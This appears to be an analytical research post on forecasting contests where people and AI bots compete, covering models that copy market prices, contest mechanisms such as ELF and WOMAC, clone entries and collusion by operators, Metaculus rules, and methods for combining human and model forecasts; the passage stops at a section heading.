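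Experiments with human opinions don't settle how much harm such influence does. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* cites some researchers who expect people to become more accurate when they see others' answers and some who expect herding. Giberson's *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* summarises a 2011 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, in which people who saw others' estimates gave less varied ones in later rounds and the average did not become more accurate. Neither work is about AI forecasts, which people might trust more or less than a stranger's.

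Some contests, such as those on Good Judgment Open, also let entrants see and copy one another's probabilities. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) notes that when someone with a good record forecasts 100%, even without an explanation, others can infer that she knows something. It also argues that contests give entrants a reason to publish misleading information, though it did not consider this an urgent problem at the time. A bot operator who publishes one forecast and submits another would have the same incentive, and could mislead many rivals at once.

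### Models that copy people

Influence also runs from people to models, for example through the ten-day-old prices that ForecastBench displays with its market questions. In 2024, Karger and colleagues found that these weren't enough to bring models level with superforecasters. By October 2025, some models were hardly doing anything else with these questions than repeating the price, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

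Bastani and colleagues found that the forecasts of GPT-4.5, then the best model on market questions, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts differed from the price by a median of half a percentage point. They add that a system with internet access could copy the market better by looking up the current price.

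The issue came up again in July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute reported that Cassi AI's system had ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the announcement left out the earlier finding about copying. It argued that nobody had examined whether the top systems forecast independently or just aggregate market prices. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. It had suggested in April, in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, that other entrants were probably looking up live prices.

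Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions. An AI system only matched the market, and in explaining one forecast, it wrote that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 rate cut, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was for a time below 90%. This is weak evidence that the superforecasters had better judgment, because an overconfident forecaster would also look good on a single event that happened.

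Dominus tried to measure how much the benchmark's entrants add to the price. As of August 11, 2026, 442 of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions had scored significantly worse than the market. None had scored significantly better after a correction for multiple tests.

Dominus describes these 442 as having scored worse than the price they were given, but it compares them with the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the one forecasters saw. The newer price was harder to beat. On questions where both prices are known, it had a Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.084 for the older one. Dominus also doesn't say whether the 527 entries exclude runs in which the model saw no price.

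A fairer standard is the score for submitting the displayed price unchanged, which Dominus puts at 70.9 on the Brier Index. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than that. This count doesn't account for luck, but it also supports the conclusion that most entrants would have scored at least as well by copying the price.

Much of a model's score can come from the price, as the institute found when it gave the same models the same questions with and without it. The models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely better than the 50 for answering 50% every time, so their departures from the price lowered their score.

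Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6. Both scores are above the 72.3 that an entrant would get by submitting the fresher price, so copying the benchmark's own prices can't explain either result. Luck is harder to rule out. Each beat the market by a statistically significant margin when tested alone (p = 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters). Dominus defends testing them alone by arguing that other people had singled them out beforehand. That argument holds for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start. But the institute singled out Cassi because of its high score, so the correction for many tests still seems appropriate for Cassi.

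The superforecasters could also see the market price, and some used it. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." On the 57 market questions from their round that have resolved, their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market price on the due date. They evidently improved on the price, although 57 questions is a small sample.

It is harder to tell which systems are copying the market price. Among the leaderboard's top 30 entries, one anonymous system was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of questions, and another on 58%. Dominus cautions that this shows only that the forecasts resemble the price, not how the systems produce them. Half of all market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, where two good independent forecasts would often be nearly the same.

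The institute does not seem to have published a direct reply to Good Judgment. When Dominus asked, though, it explained that entrants on the main leaderboard may use any tools they like, so the price on the due date is the right standard for them. That standard doesn't stop anyone from copying, but readers can easily recognise copying in the scores if they know what score a copier would get. Dominus recommends that the benchmark publish that score.

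Copying matters more to someone who combines several forecasts than to someone who wants one good probability. Suppose the market price is 80%, an AI system copies it, and an independent forecaster gives 60%. The average of the price and the independent forecast is 70%. Including the system's forecast raises the average to 73%, although it adds no information. If traders then treat the system's forecast as confirmation of the price, they count the same evidence twice.

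### Human forecasters who use AI

Human forecasts may not be independent of models either. De Neufville writes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. This is one forecaster's testimony, and we can't tell from it how many people do this or how much it changes their probabilities. The Metaculus Cup permits such tools, so a human entrant on its leaderboard may be forecasting alone, working with a chatbot, or pasting in a model's answer.

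People who use the model's forecast without disclosing it can look more accurate than they are without help. In the example with equally precise signals, an unaided person and the model both have an error variance of 1. A person who sees the model's forecast and averages it with her own signal has an error variance of 0.5. In a contest between this person and the model, people would appear far more accurate than the model, although unaided people are only as accurate as it is.

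Seeing the model's forecast can also make good forecasters worse. If a person's own signal has an error variance of 0.25 and she gives the model's forecast equal weight, the error variance of her forecast rises to 0.31. Someone who copies the model will tie with it, however well she could have done alone. So the direction of the bias depends on how skilled people are and how well they use the model, and an organiser who knows neither can't correct for it.

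This uncertainty matters most when the contest is close. Wilson reports that Metaculus's team of Pros led the best bots by only 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 comparison. If some Pros consulted models, that result is weak evidence of how they would have done without them. It would still be a fair comparison between the bots and experts who use whatever tools they have.

ForecastBench's July 2024 human baseline is old, but that is an advantage here because superforecasters then had much less to gain from consulting a model. Karger and colleagues found that the best models of the time did only about as well as the median of ordinary members of the public. Participants in the new round will have far better models available. Unless the institute restricts or records their use of models, a better human score in that round could reflect better forecasters, better models or both.

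Undisclosed use of a model also spoils attempts to combine its forecasts with people's. An organiser might average the model's forecast with a person's, not knowing that the person has already given the model half the weight. The model then has three quarters of the weight, and the error variance is 0.625. Using the person's forecast alone would have given a lower variance of 0.5.

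## Contest rules for a field of people and models

An organiser can try to keep forecasts truthful by changing the rule for picking a winner, or by restricting who may enter and what entrants can see. Most theory about picking a winner assumes that each entry belongs to a different person, whose errors are independent of the others'. Bots break that assumption because one operator can enter many of them, and separate operators often build on the same model.

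### Why a strictly truthful contest needs a lottery

Witkowski and colleagues' theorem that no contest without a lottery can be strictly truthful holds for any number of questions. With a single yes-no question, an entrant's report can have one of four patterns of winning and losing across the two outcomes. Ten questions have 1,024 possible outcomes, which allow far more patterns. But the number of patterns is still finite and the number of possible reports is infinite, so some different reports must win in exactly the same cases.

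A lottery avoids this because an entrant's chance of winning can change slightly whenever her report does. But some lotteries still reward misreporting. Suppose the organiser gives two entrants chances of winning in proportion to their scores, where a score is 1 minus the Brier score. If both believe 90% and one reports it, the other does best by reporting about 79%. When the answer is No, both score badly, so a slightly better score gives her a much larger share of the total.

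Witkowski and colleagues adjust the chances by subtraction instead. Their Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF, gives entrant i a chance of

1/n + (1/n) × (Sᵢ − the average S of the other entrants),

where n is the number of entrants and S is a strictly proper score between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the Brier score. Everyone starts with an equal chance, which rises or falls with her score relative to the others. The chances are never negative and always add up to 1. Truthful reports are best for the same reason as under the peer score: an entrant can't affect what the organiser subtracts.

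Suppose Maya believes an event is 80% likely and Tom reports 90%. Exaggerating would help Maya if the forecaster with the better score always won, but under ELF her chance of winning is 50.5% if she reports 80% and 49.4% if she reports 95%.

Truthful reporting is still Maya's best strategy even if she thinks Tom knows more than she does. This matters when people and models compete together, because a person may suspect that a model has read more. Some earlier schemes lack this property. Suppose an organiser multiplies Maya's score by Tom's reported probability. If she believes that Tom always reports 100% or 0% and is always right, her score counts only when the answer is Yes, so she should report 100% however likely she thinks Yes is.

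With several questions, ELF averages each entrant's chance of winning over all of them, which is equivalent to drawing one question at random and holding the lottery on that. Truthful reports remain best even if the questions are closely related. The most accurate entrant has the best chance of winning, but luck mostly decides who gets the prize, because with n entrants nobody's chance can exceed 2/n. A perfect forecaster among 100 entrants wins at most 2% of the time. For two entrants and one question, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no strictly truthful contest that always favours the better forecaster picks her more often than ELF does.

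### How many questions it takes to find the best forecaster

I-ELF, the version for independent questions, holds a separate lottery on each question. The winner of each lottery gets a point, and the entrant with the most points gets the prize. An entrant with a 55% chance of winning each point against a single rival wins about 84% of contests with 100 questions and 98% of those with 400. Entrants do best by reporting truthfully as long as nothing they could learn about one question would change their beliefs about another.

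In a large field, each entrant wins few of the points. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) shows that with n entrants, I-ELF (called ELF there) needs a number of questions that grows like n log n. The original analysis had only shown that about n² log n were enough. The number can't be much lower than n log n. If one entrant is always right and the other n − 1 are always wrong, she wins each point with a chance of 2/n, and each of the others wins it with a chance just under 1/n. Unless there are many more questions than entrants, one of the others will probably overtake her by luck.

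Frongillo and colleagues get this down to log n by giving up exact truthfulness. Their method, Multiplicative Weights, comes from machine learning. It holds one lottery at the end, in which each entrant's chance is proportional to

exp(η × her total score),

where η is a small number that the organiser chooses. A single question can then change an entrant's chance only slightly, and almost in proportion to her score on it. Maximising the chance of winning is therefore nearly the same as maximising the expected score. For η below 1/4, any report further than 4η from an entrant's belief is worse for her than some other report, whatever the rivals do.

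The table shows, from their formulas, how many questions guarantee with 95% probability that the winner's average squared distance from the true probabilities is within 0.1 of the best entrant's.

| Rule | Growth | 100 entrants | 1,000 entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-ELF | n log n | 444,000 | 5.6 million |
| Multiplicative Weights | log n | 166,000 | 212,000 |
| Best total score, if all report truthfully | log n | 1,500 | 2,000 |

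These are worst-case guarantees, and an organiser may need far fewer questions in practice, but a Metaculus season has only 300 to 500. If an organiser sets η at 0.0125, sensible reports stay within 5 percentage points of belief. An entrant who then beats 99 rivals with identical scores by a large margin, 0.05 Brier points on each of 300 questions, has only a 1.2% chance of winning, against just under 1% for each rival.

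In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) say they know of no meaningful contest that has used either method. They think organisers avoid these methods partly because chance affects who wins.

### Questions that move together

An organiser learns less about forecasters' skill from related questions than from independent ones. If 100 questions always have the same answer, asking all of them is no more informative than asking one. The same is true of the contest in which a hidden coin sets the chance of heads for every flip, because only the hidden coin matters.

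*Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) measures correlation between questions with a block size b. Each question may depend strongly on a block of at most b questions, including itself, while all the questions outside the block can together change its probability only slightly. Multiplicative Weights still works under this condition, but the guarantee needs a number of questions that grows like b² log n, so blocks of five need 25 times as many questions as blocks of one.

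Their example is a set of local elections, with each US state as a block. For the winner to be within 0.1 of the best, however, their theorem requires "slightly" to mean by less than half a percentage point. A national swing towards one party would shift close races by more than that. I-ELF loses its guarantee of truthfulness when questions are related, but the single-lottery version keeps it. Metaculus has a simpler remedy, giving less weight to questions it judges highly correlated with others in the same tournament.

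### Scoring entrants against their best peers

Srinivasan and colleagues wanted a contest without a lottery. They argue that random outcomes cause the bad incentives, not competition itself. Suppose ten equally skilled entrants forecast a number. Their forecasts lie close together, and the outcome usually lands far outside the group. If everyone reports truthfully, each entrant wins 10% of the time. But if one entrant instead reports a number just beyond one edge of the group, her forecast is closest whenever the outcome lands on that side. This "outflanking" raises her chance of winning to nearly 50%.

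Entrants would have much less to gain from misreporting if the organiser could score forecasts against the true probabilities instead of the outcomes. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that truthful reporting is then an equilibrium under certain assumptions about entrants' beliefs and errors. This guarantee is weaker than ELF's because it holds only if everyone else is truthful too. They also show that the best forecaster is more likely to win when the organiser scores against a less noisy estimate of the true probabilities.

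WOMAC, short for "Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd", makes such an estimate from the forecasts themselves. To score one entrant on one question, the organiser does the following:

1. Set aside that entrant's forecasts and the outcome of that question.
2. Rank the other entrants by their Brier scores on the remaining questions.
3. Average the forecasts that the best of them, perhaps the top 5%, gave on the question.
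4. Score the entrant by the squared distance between her forecast and that average.

The entrant with the lowest total score wins. If an event with a 5% chance happens, an entrant who forecast 6% gets a very poor Brier score. WOMAC might instead compare her 6% with a peer average of 4%, which leaves her almost no penalty.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested WOMAC scores on two past contests between people, one with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions, the other with 304 forecasters and 58 questions. They scored everyone on random sets of 5 to 40 questions and checked how well those scores predicted Brier scores on ten other questions. WOMAC scores were better predictors than ordinary Brier scores in both contests. Cutting the larger field to 100 forecasters made little difference.

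The tests can't show whether people would forecast truthfully under WOMAC, because nobody in those contests expected to be scored by it. Srinivasan and colleagues say the method is too complex for them to analyse its incentives directly. Because it has no lottery, it can't guarantee that truthful reporting is strictly the best strategy against every possible set of rivals. The researchers think entrants are unlikely to try to predict their peers instead of the events, because the reference average includes only peers who have done well against real outcomes.

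### What clones do to each method

Suppose a person has a score of 0.9 on a question and a model has 0.8. In an ELF lottery between the two, the person wins 55% of the time. If the model's operator enters three copies, there are four entrants, and the person's chance falls to

1/4 + (1/4) × (0.9 − 0.8) = 27.5%.

Each copy has a chance of about 24.2%, so the operator now wins 72.5% of the time with the worse forecaster. With ten copies, the person's chance is 10%. This happens even when every report is truthful, because ELF guarantees that an entrant can't gain by misreporting but doesn't prevent her from entering more than once.

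I-ELF and Multiplicative Weights reduce the problem only if there are many questions. Suppose the scores above are typical of the whole contest. Over 100 questions, three copies cut the person's chance of winning under I-ELF from about 84% to about 45%. Under Multiplicative Weights with η at 0.0125, she needs about 880 questions before her chance matches that of the three copies combined.

WOMAC has a different weakness. Its theory assumes that entrants' errors are independent, so that once you know the true probability, one entrant's forecast doesn't help you predict another's. The method leaves an entrant's own forecast out of her reference average, but not her clones' forecasts. Clones have similar records, so they tend to enter the top 5% together. In a field of 100, that group has about five members. If six copies of the best model enter, the other five could fill the group whichever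 copy the organiser is scoring.

Say the true probability is 60%, the copies all report 75% and a person reports 65%. Her expected Brier score is 0.2425, better than the copies' 0.2625. But if the copies make up the reference average, WOMAC gives each copy a perfect score and her a penalty of 0.01. She would improve her WOMAC score by reporting 75% too. The copies need a good record against outcomes to get into the top group, so this protects shared errors only when the model is strong.

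Operators who have never met can enter near-copies of each other's bots, so banning second entries wouldn't remove the problem. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, 34 of the 39 bot makers who answered a survey about the fall 2025 season used one of the leading models. An organiser who knew which models each bot ran could exclude related bots from one another's reference averages. Deciding which bots are related is harder when most of them blend several models.

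### Second entries and collusion under peer scores

Some algebra shows what an extra entry does to peer scores. The definition given earlier is equivalent to

peer score = 100 × n/(n − 1) × (own log score − average log score of all n entrants).

When everyone answers a question, an extra entry changes the average and the factor n/(n − 1), but both are the same for all entrants, so the scores and the gaps between them change while the order does not. For example, if Ana, Ben and Chloe report 60%, 80% and 90% on a question that resolves Yes, adding a deliberately poor entry of 10% still leaves Chloe first, Ben second and Ana third.

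| Entrant | Peer score before | Peer score after |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | −34.7 | +36.6 |
| Ben | +8.5 | +75.0 |
| Chloe | +26.2 | +90.7 |
| Poor entry | | −202.3 |

The ranking stays the same, but the prize shares can change. If this question were the whole tournament and Metaculus split the pool by squared scores, Ben's share would rise from 10% to 37%, and Chloe's would fall from 90% to 54%. The owner of the poor entry loses no money, because Metaculus neither pays nor charges entrants with negative totals. Copies of a strong entry have the opposite effect, because they lower everyone else's scores, push some entrants below zero and leave a larger share of the pool to those at the top.

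An extra entry can also change the rankings when entrants skip questions, because a skipped question always scores zero. In a field of 100, an extra entry whose log score is 2 worse than average adds about 2 points to the score of every other entrant who answers. Over 300 questions, an entrant who answers them all thereby gains about 600 points on one who skips them all. For comparison, the winning bot of spring 2026 had 5,442 points.

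Entrants can also collude by agreeing on a forecast. If two operators believe 60% and 80% and both report 70%, their combined Brier score improves by 0.02 and their combined peer score rises, whether or not the event happens. Under ELF in a field of ten, this raises the chance that one of them wins by about 0.2 percentage points. The gain is small but certain, so it should appeal to operators who have agreed to share the prize. The average of their forecasts is still 70%, but the organiser no longer learns that they disagreed.

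### Does Metaculus's prize split reward risk?

Metaculus introduced the squared split in March 2024. Sylvain's *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* gives an example in which three entrants have totals of 1,200, 600 and 300 points, and two have negative totals. The first three split a $1,000 pool, getting $762, $190 and $48.

Sylvain explains in *New Tournament Scoring* that Metaculus chose the squared split because it wanted most of the money to go to the best few forecasters without one person taking nearly everything, as had sometimes happened. Paying in proportion to total score spread the pool too thinly. When Metaculus applied the squared split to past tournaments, the top forecaster got 21% on average and the top ten got 73%, compared with 41% and 61% under the old rule. A question that everyone finds easy doesn't change the prizes, because all the peer scores on it are zero.

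Squaring does reward risk, however. The average of a squared total equals the square of the average total plus the total's variance, so an entrant gains from less predictable scores. Treating negative totals as zero also rewards risk, as does the $50 minimum prize for tournaments ending after June 1, 2025.

How much this matters depends on the entrant. Judging by Metaculus's published margin of error, the spring 2026 winner's total had a standard deviation of about 540 points. Suppose exaggerating lowers an entrant's expected total by 100 points and raises the standard deviation by a quarter. For a bot with an expected total of 500, the average squared total rises by about 4%, so the bot gains by exaggerating. For a bot with an expected total of 5,400, it falls by about 3%. As the number of questions grows, a good forecaster's expected total grows faster than its standard deviation, which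 is why Metaculus can call the rule "essentially proper" for tournaments with many independent questions. That description is more accurate for the leaders than for the middle of the field, and for a season of 300 questions than for a cup with 50.

### Rules for bots and their operators

Metaculus' general rules, last changed in June 2025, let each person enter a competition only once and void all entries from anyone who enters more than once. Bots can't win prizes unless a competition's own rules permit it. People may use AI tools if their submissions "reflect their own decisions and understanding", a condition that is close to impossible to check.

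For its bot contests, Metaculus allows one prize-eligible bot per user and bans humans in the loop. Bot makers must share their code or a description of it and let a Metaculus employee inspect the code. Under the 2024 rules, the ban means that an operator's own opinion on a question may not influence the bot. The operator also may not look at the bot's forecasts on open questions and then adjust the program, because that would let in the operator's opinion indirectly. Bots may use or copy any forecast that the public can see, on Metaculus or elsewhere.

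Code inspection can reveal a line that pushes every forecast towards 0% or 100%, but not why the operator wrote it. It could detect clones more reliably, if Metaculus compared the bots' models and prompts. The limit of one prize-eligible bot also seems to restrict prizes, not entries. Two bots named after the company Preseen finished second and fifth in spring 2026. There's no sign that either was entered to help the other, but a second bot that can't win a prize can still shift everyone's peer scores and take the opposite side from the first on a shared uncertainty.

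Ranking by the sum of peer scores, not the average, makes it harder to win through luck on a few questions. If the ranking used averages, an operator could enter many bots on a few questions each and have a good chance of topping the table with one of them. In spring 2026, a bot called futuresearch answered only 51 questions and came 41st, though its average would have put it in the top five.

Metaculus also hides forecasts to prevent copying. Bots can't see the Pros' forecasts, and many tournament questions for people begin with a period when the Community Prediction is hidden. Metaculus sometimes gives forecasts from that period extra weight so that entrants don't wait for it to end.

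It is less clear whether bots count towards the Community Prediction. Metaculus' software can include or exclude them for each question. In September 2025 the developers treated inclusion as a sign that a question belonged to a bot contest, which suggests that bots were normally excluded from other questions. They were also discussing a change. If bots do count, dozens of similar ones could pull the published median towards their shared errors.

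### One contest or two

In a mixed contest, people and bots answer the same questions over the same period, so nobody has to adjust for old forecasts or different opponents. The contest also shows how people do against bots when both are trying to win. Metaculus recommends the Metaculus Cup to bot makers as a way to compare themselves with people. Bots can't win money there, so their operators have no cash reason to exaggerate forecasts or enter clones. They may still want a high place, because a company that sells forecasts can advertise the result, which could easily be worth more than a share of $5,000.

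Metaculus pays bots in its $7,500 Market Pulse tournament, where entrants must keep updating their forecasts on numeric questions. This suits bots, which can rerun every forecast each hour. A person who can check the questions only twice a week will have outdated forecasts for longer, which will lower her time-averaged score even if her judgement is better.

One reason to hold separate contests is that bots can far outnumber people. Metaculus had 173 bots and ten Pros in spring 2026. If all 183 had been equally skilled and their luck independent, a bot would have come first 95% of the time. A bot's first place would therefore be very weak evidence that bots forecast better than people. Clones tend to do well or badly together, so the true figure would be lower, but nobody knows by how much. Metaculus gives a similar reason for trusting its comparison between two teams more than a joint ranking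 of individuals.

Separate contests also let the organiser suit the rules to the entrants. Bots can answer a new question every two hours, whereas the Pros need days. Inspectors can read a bot's code but can't check how a person reached her forecast. Separation keeps clones and poor second entries from affecting what people are paid, though clones can still fill places on the bot team. However, peer scores from separate contests aren't comparable, so Metaculus has to rely on head-to-head scores between teams.

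## How to combine human and machine probabilities

Two people, Rosa and Sam, and three bots forecast the same event. Rosa gives it a 50% chance, Sam 95%, and the bots 70%, 75% and 80%. On past questions, Rosa's Brier score averaged 0.20, Sam's 0.10 and each bot's 0.15. An organiser can combine these forecasts into a single probability in several ways, with results from 74% to 87%.

### Six methods on the same five forecasts

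| Method | Result | Works well if |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 74.0% | Forecasters are about equally accurate and their errors mostly independent |
| Median | 75.0% | A few forecasts may be badly wrong |
| Average of log-odds | 77.8% | Very confident forecasters have strong evidence |
| Weights by past accuracy | 77.1% | Past scores reflect lasting skill and errors are independent |
| Average of log-odds, extremised | 86.8% | Forecasters hold different evidence |
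| Trained combiner | 83.1% | Future questions and forecasters resemble past ones |

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 for 50%, 2.94 for 95% and 6.91 for 99.9%. The organiser averages the five log-odds to get x = 1.26, then converts x back to a probability with 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which gives 78%. This method gives confident forecasters more influence than taking the mean or median of the probabilities. If Sam exaggerated from 95% to 99.9%, the combined forecast would rise from 78% to 89%, while the mean would rise only from 74% to 75% and the median wouldn't change.

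A simple way to weight forecasters by past accuracy is to make each weight proportional to 1 divided by the forecaster's past Brier score. Sam then gets 29% of the weight, Rosa 14% and each bot 19%. The three bots together get 57%, even if they always make the same mistakes.

Extremising multiplies the log-odds by a factor above 1, here 1.5. A trained combiner is a statistical model that learns from resolved questions how to turn several forecasts into one. The example uses a weighted sum of log-odds, with made-up weights of 0.4 each for Rosa and Sam and 0.2, 0.6 and −0.3 for the bots. A negative weight can make sense if a bot errs in the same direction as the others but by more, because subtracting part of its forecast cancels some of the shared error.

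The mean has one guarantee. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, cite an identity that holds for every question:

Brier score of the mean = average Brier score of the members − average squared distance of the members from the mean.

If the event happens, the five forecasters' average score is 0.089 and the spread of their forecasts is 0.021. The mean forecast scores the difference, 0.068. Because the spread is never negative, the mean forecast never does worse than its average member. It can do worse than the best member, as it does here, since Sam alone would have scored 0.0025. Douven (2026) points out in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* that this identity doesn't show that more disagreement is better, because adding a wild forecast raises both the spread and the average member's error.

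### What a group is worth when its members err together

How much averaging helps depends on whether errors cancel. Let each of n forecasts have an error variance of σ², with a correlation of r between any two errors. The variance of the sum of the errors contains n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ² × (r + (1 − r)/n).

Averaging n equally accurate forecasters whose errors have pairwise correlation r is equivalent to averaging 1/(r + (1 − r)/n) independent ones. Adding forecasters shrinks only the (1 − r)/n term. With r = 0.8, a hundred bots are therefore equivalent to about 1.25 independent forecasters, and a million to hardly more. Ten people with r = 0.3 are equivalent to about 2.7.

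Forecasts of Covid-19 cases in the US show how large the loss can be. According to *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), the combined forecast was 34% better than a simple baseline, but in theory it would have been 97% better if the models' errors had been independent and unbiased. Most of the models probably also had some bias, which averaging can't remove if they share it.

A few forecasters who think in different ways can be more accurate than many who think alike. In *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, people estimated probabilities for 48 matches, and the researchers measured their errors against betting odds. The average of one analytical and one intuitive judge was off by 13.9 percentage points, compared with 16.2 for the average of ten analytical judges and 14.7 for ten intuitive judges.

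### How correlated different models' errors are

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude and about 0.75 for each of the other pairs, an average of 0.77. By the formula above, the three models together were equivalent to 1.18 independent ones. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed the average. Spiro cites earlier research in which the correlation between people's errors was typically 0.1 to 0.3.

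These correlations probably overstate how much the models share mistakes. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so every forecaster's error includes the same luck in how the event turned out. If events have a true chance of 50% and two forecasters independently misjudge that chance by about 10 percentage points, each forecaster's error has a variance of 0.01 from the misjudgment and 0.25 from luck. The luck is common to both, so their errors have a correlation of 0.25/0.26, or 0.96, even though their misjudgments are unrelated. The figures of 0.8 for bots and 0.3 for people are therefore useful as illustrations but not as direct inputs to the formula.

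Spiro's data contain firmer evidence of a shared mistake. All three models overestimated the chance of Yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would leave a bias of 11 points.

Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic avoided the problem of luck by comparing forecasts with one another. On 113 questions from a 2025 Metaculus bot contest, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave similar probabilities. Grok 4 and a version of GPT-OSS-120B trained for forecasting differed more from those three. But similar forecasts don't prove shared errors, since good forecasters should often agree.

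The researchers therefore also scored all 101 ways of drawing five forecasts from these models, with at most three from any one. The best combination had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Excluding Grok, which was only the third most accurate model on its own, lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other. The researchers give no margins of error, and they chose the best combination using the same questions they scored it on.

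### Weighting people and bots as groups

Now let an organiser have forecasts from the hundred bots and the ten people. Everyone is equally accurate individually, with an error variance of 1, and people's errors are independent of the bots'. The people's average has a variance of 0.37 and the bots' average 0.802. If the people get a total weight of w, the combined variance is

0.37w² + 0.802(1 − w)².

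This is smallest when each group's weight is inversely proportional to its variance, so w = 0.802/(0.37 + 0.802), or 68%.

| Method | Weight on people | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| Average all 110 forecasts | 9% | 0.67 |
| Average each group, then take the midpoint | 50% | 0.29 |
| Best weights | 68% | 0.25 |
| Ignore the bots | 100% | 0.37 |

Giving every forecaster equal weight is worse here than ignoring the bots. Taking the midpoint of the human average and the bot average gets most of the possible benefit, and the organiser doesn't have to estimate any correlations.

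The two groups are unlikely to be fully independent, since models learn from human writing and people consult models. If each person's error had a correlation of 0.2 with each bot's, the best weight on people would rise to 78% and the variance to 0.33. At a correlation of 0.37, the best weight on the bots would be zero. The problem may worsen as models improve. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Jeddi and colleagues that more accurate models' forecasts are more correlated with human averages, though part of that correlation is harmless agreement on the right answer.

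### One person and one model

For a single person and a single model, let s and m be the standard deviations of their errors and r the correlation between them. If the model gets a weight of w, the combined variance is

(1 − w)²s² + w²m² + 2w(1 − w)rsm.

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight on the model:

w = (s² − rsm) / (s² + m² − 2rsm).

The table uses s = 1 and m = 1.25, so the model's error variance is 56% larger than the person's.

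| Correlation | Best weight on model | Variance with best weight | Variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.14 |
| 0.9 | −40% | 0.95 | 1.20 |

The person alone has a variance of 1, so the less accurate model helps whenever r is below s/m, which is 0.8 here. If r is exactly 0.8 and the person is 10 points too high, the model will on average be 10 points too high as well, with some unrelated error on top. Moving towards the model would only add noise. Above 0.8, the model tends to miss in the same direction as the person but by more, so the best combination gives the model a negative weight. Negative weights are risky in practice because a small mistake in estimating r can make them much too large.

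Equal weights can also reduce accuracy when the person is the weaker forecaster. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a contest in predicting the success of new ventures. Combining the best human expert with the best model gave a less accurate ranking than the model alone.

### Learning the weights from past questions

An organiser never sees the true probabilities, so she can't calculate s, m and r directly. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, give the best weight in terms of things she can see. Let e be the existing forecast minus the outcome, and d the model's forecast minus the existing one. The best weight on the model is

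−(average of d × e) / (average of d²).

The model should get a positive weight if it tends to be lower than the existing forecast when that forecast is too high, and higher when it is too low. The weight depends on d, the model's probability minus the existing forecast, and e, the existing forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0). Luck in the outcomes averages out because it is unrelated to d. If the average of d × e is −0.01 and the average of d² is 0.04, the model should get a weight of 0.01/0.04, or 25%, which improves the Brier score by 0.01²/0.04, or 0.0025.

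Tiwari and colleagues applied this idea to 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical method. Even the best of their four models had a Brier score 25% worse than the existing forecasts, but adding the models to those forecasts improved their score by about 3%. The models' total weight averaged 20% on the market and crowd questions with the fewest participants and 3% on those with the most.

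The models had not seen the existing forecasts. When they did, the value of combining fell by about half. *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* found that GPT-4 and Claude 2 forecast better after seeing the human median, but that simply averaging human and machine forecasts was more accurate. An organiser should therefore collect the model's forecast before showing it anyone else's.

Weights based on few questions are unreliable, so Tiwari and colleagues blend two sets of weights, one fitted to all past questions and one fitted only to questions from the same source. The source-specific weights make up n/(n + 50) of the blend, where n is the number of past questions from that source. Their share is one-sixth with ten questions and half with 50.

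Peng and colleagues tested learned weights on pairs of models from ForecastBench, each weaker than the best model in its comparison group. With learned weights, 28% of the pairs matched or beat the best model, compared with 6% with a simple mean. Adding more than three models brought little gain. But the researchers split the questions randomly into training and test sets, so both sets covered the same period. Weights that suited that period's unexpected events could perform better in the test than they would on later questions.

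Douven's test is stricter in this respect. He trained combiners on 160 older questions and tested them on 94 that resolved after all fifteen models' training data ended. Logistic regression had a Brier score of 0.241, compared with 0.313 for the mean. But answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so much of the improvement may have come from pulling overconfident forecasts towards 50%.

Douven argues that the combiner favoured models with independent errors over accurate ones. The size of a model's weight correlated at 0.48 with the independence of its errors and at −0.08 with its accuracy rank. With only fifteen models, the 0.48 correlation could be due to chance.

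### When to extremise

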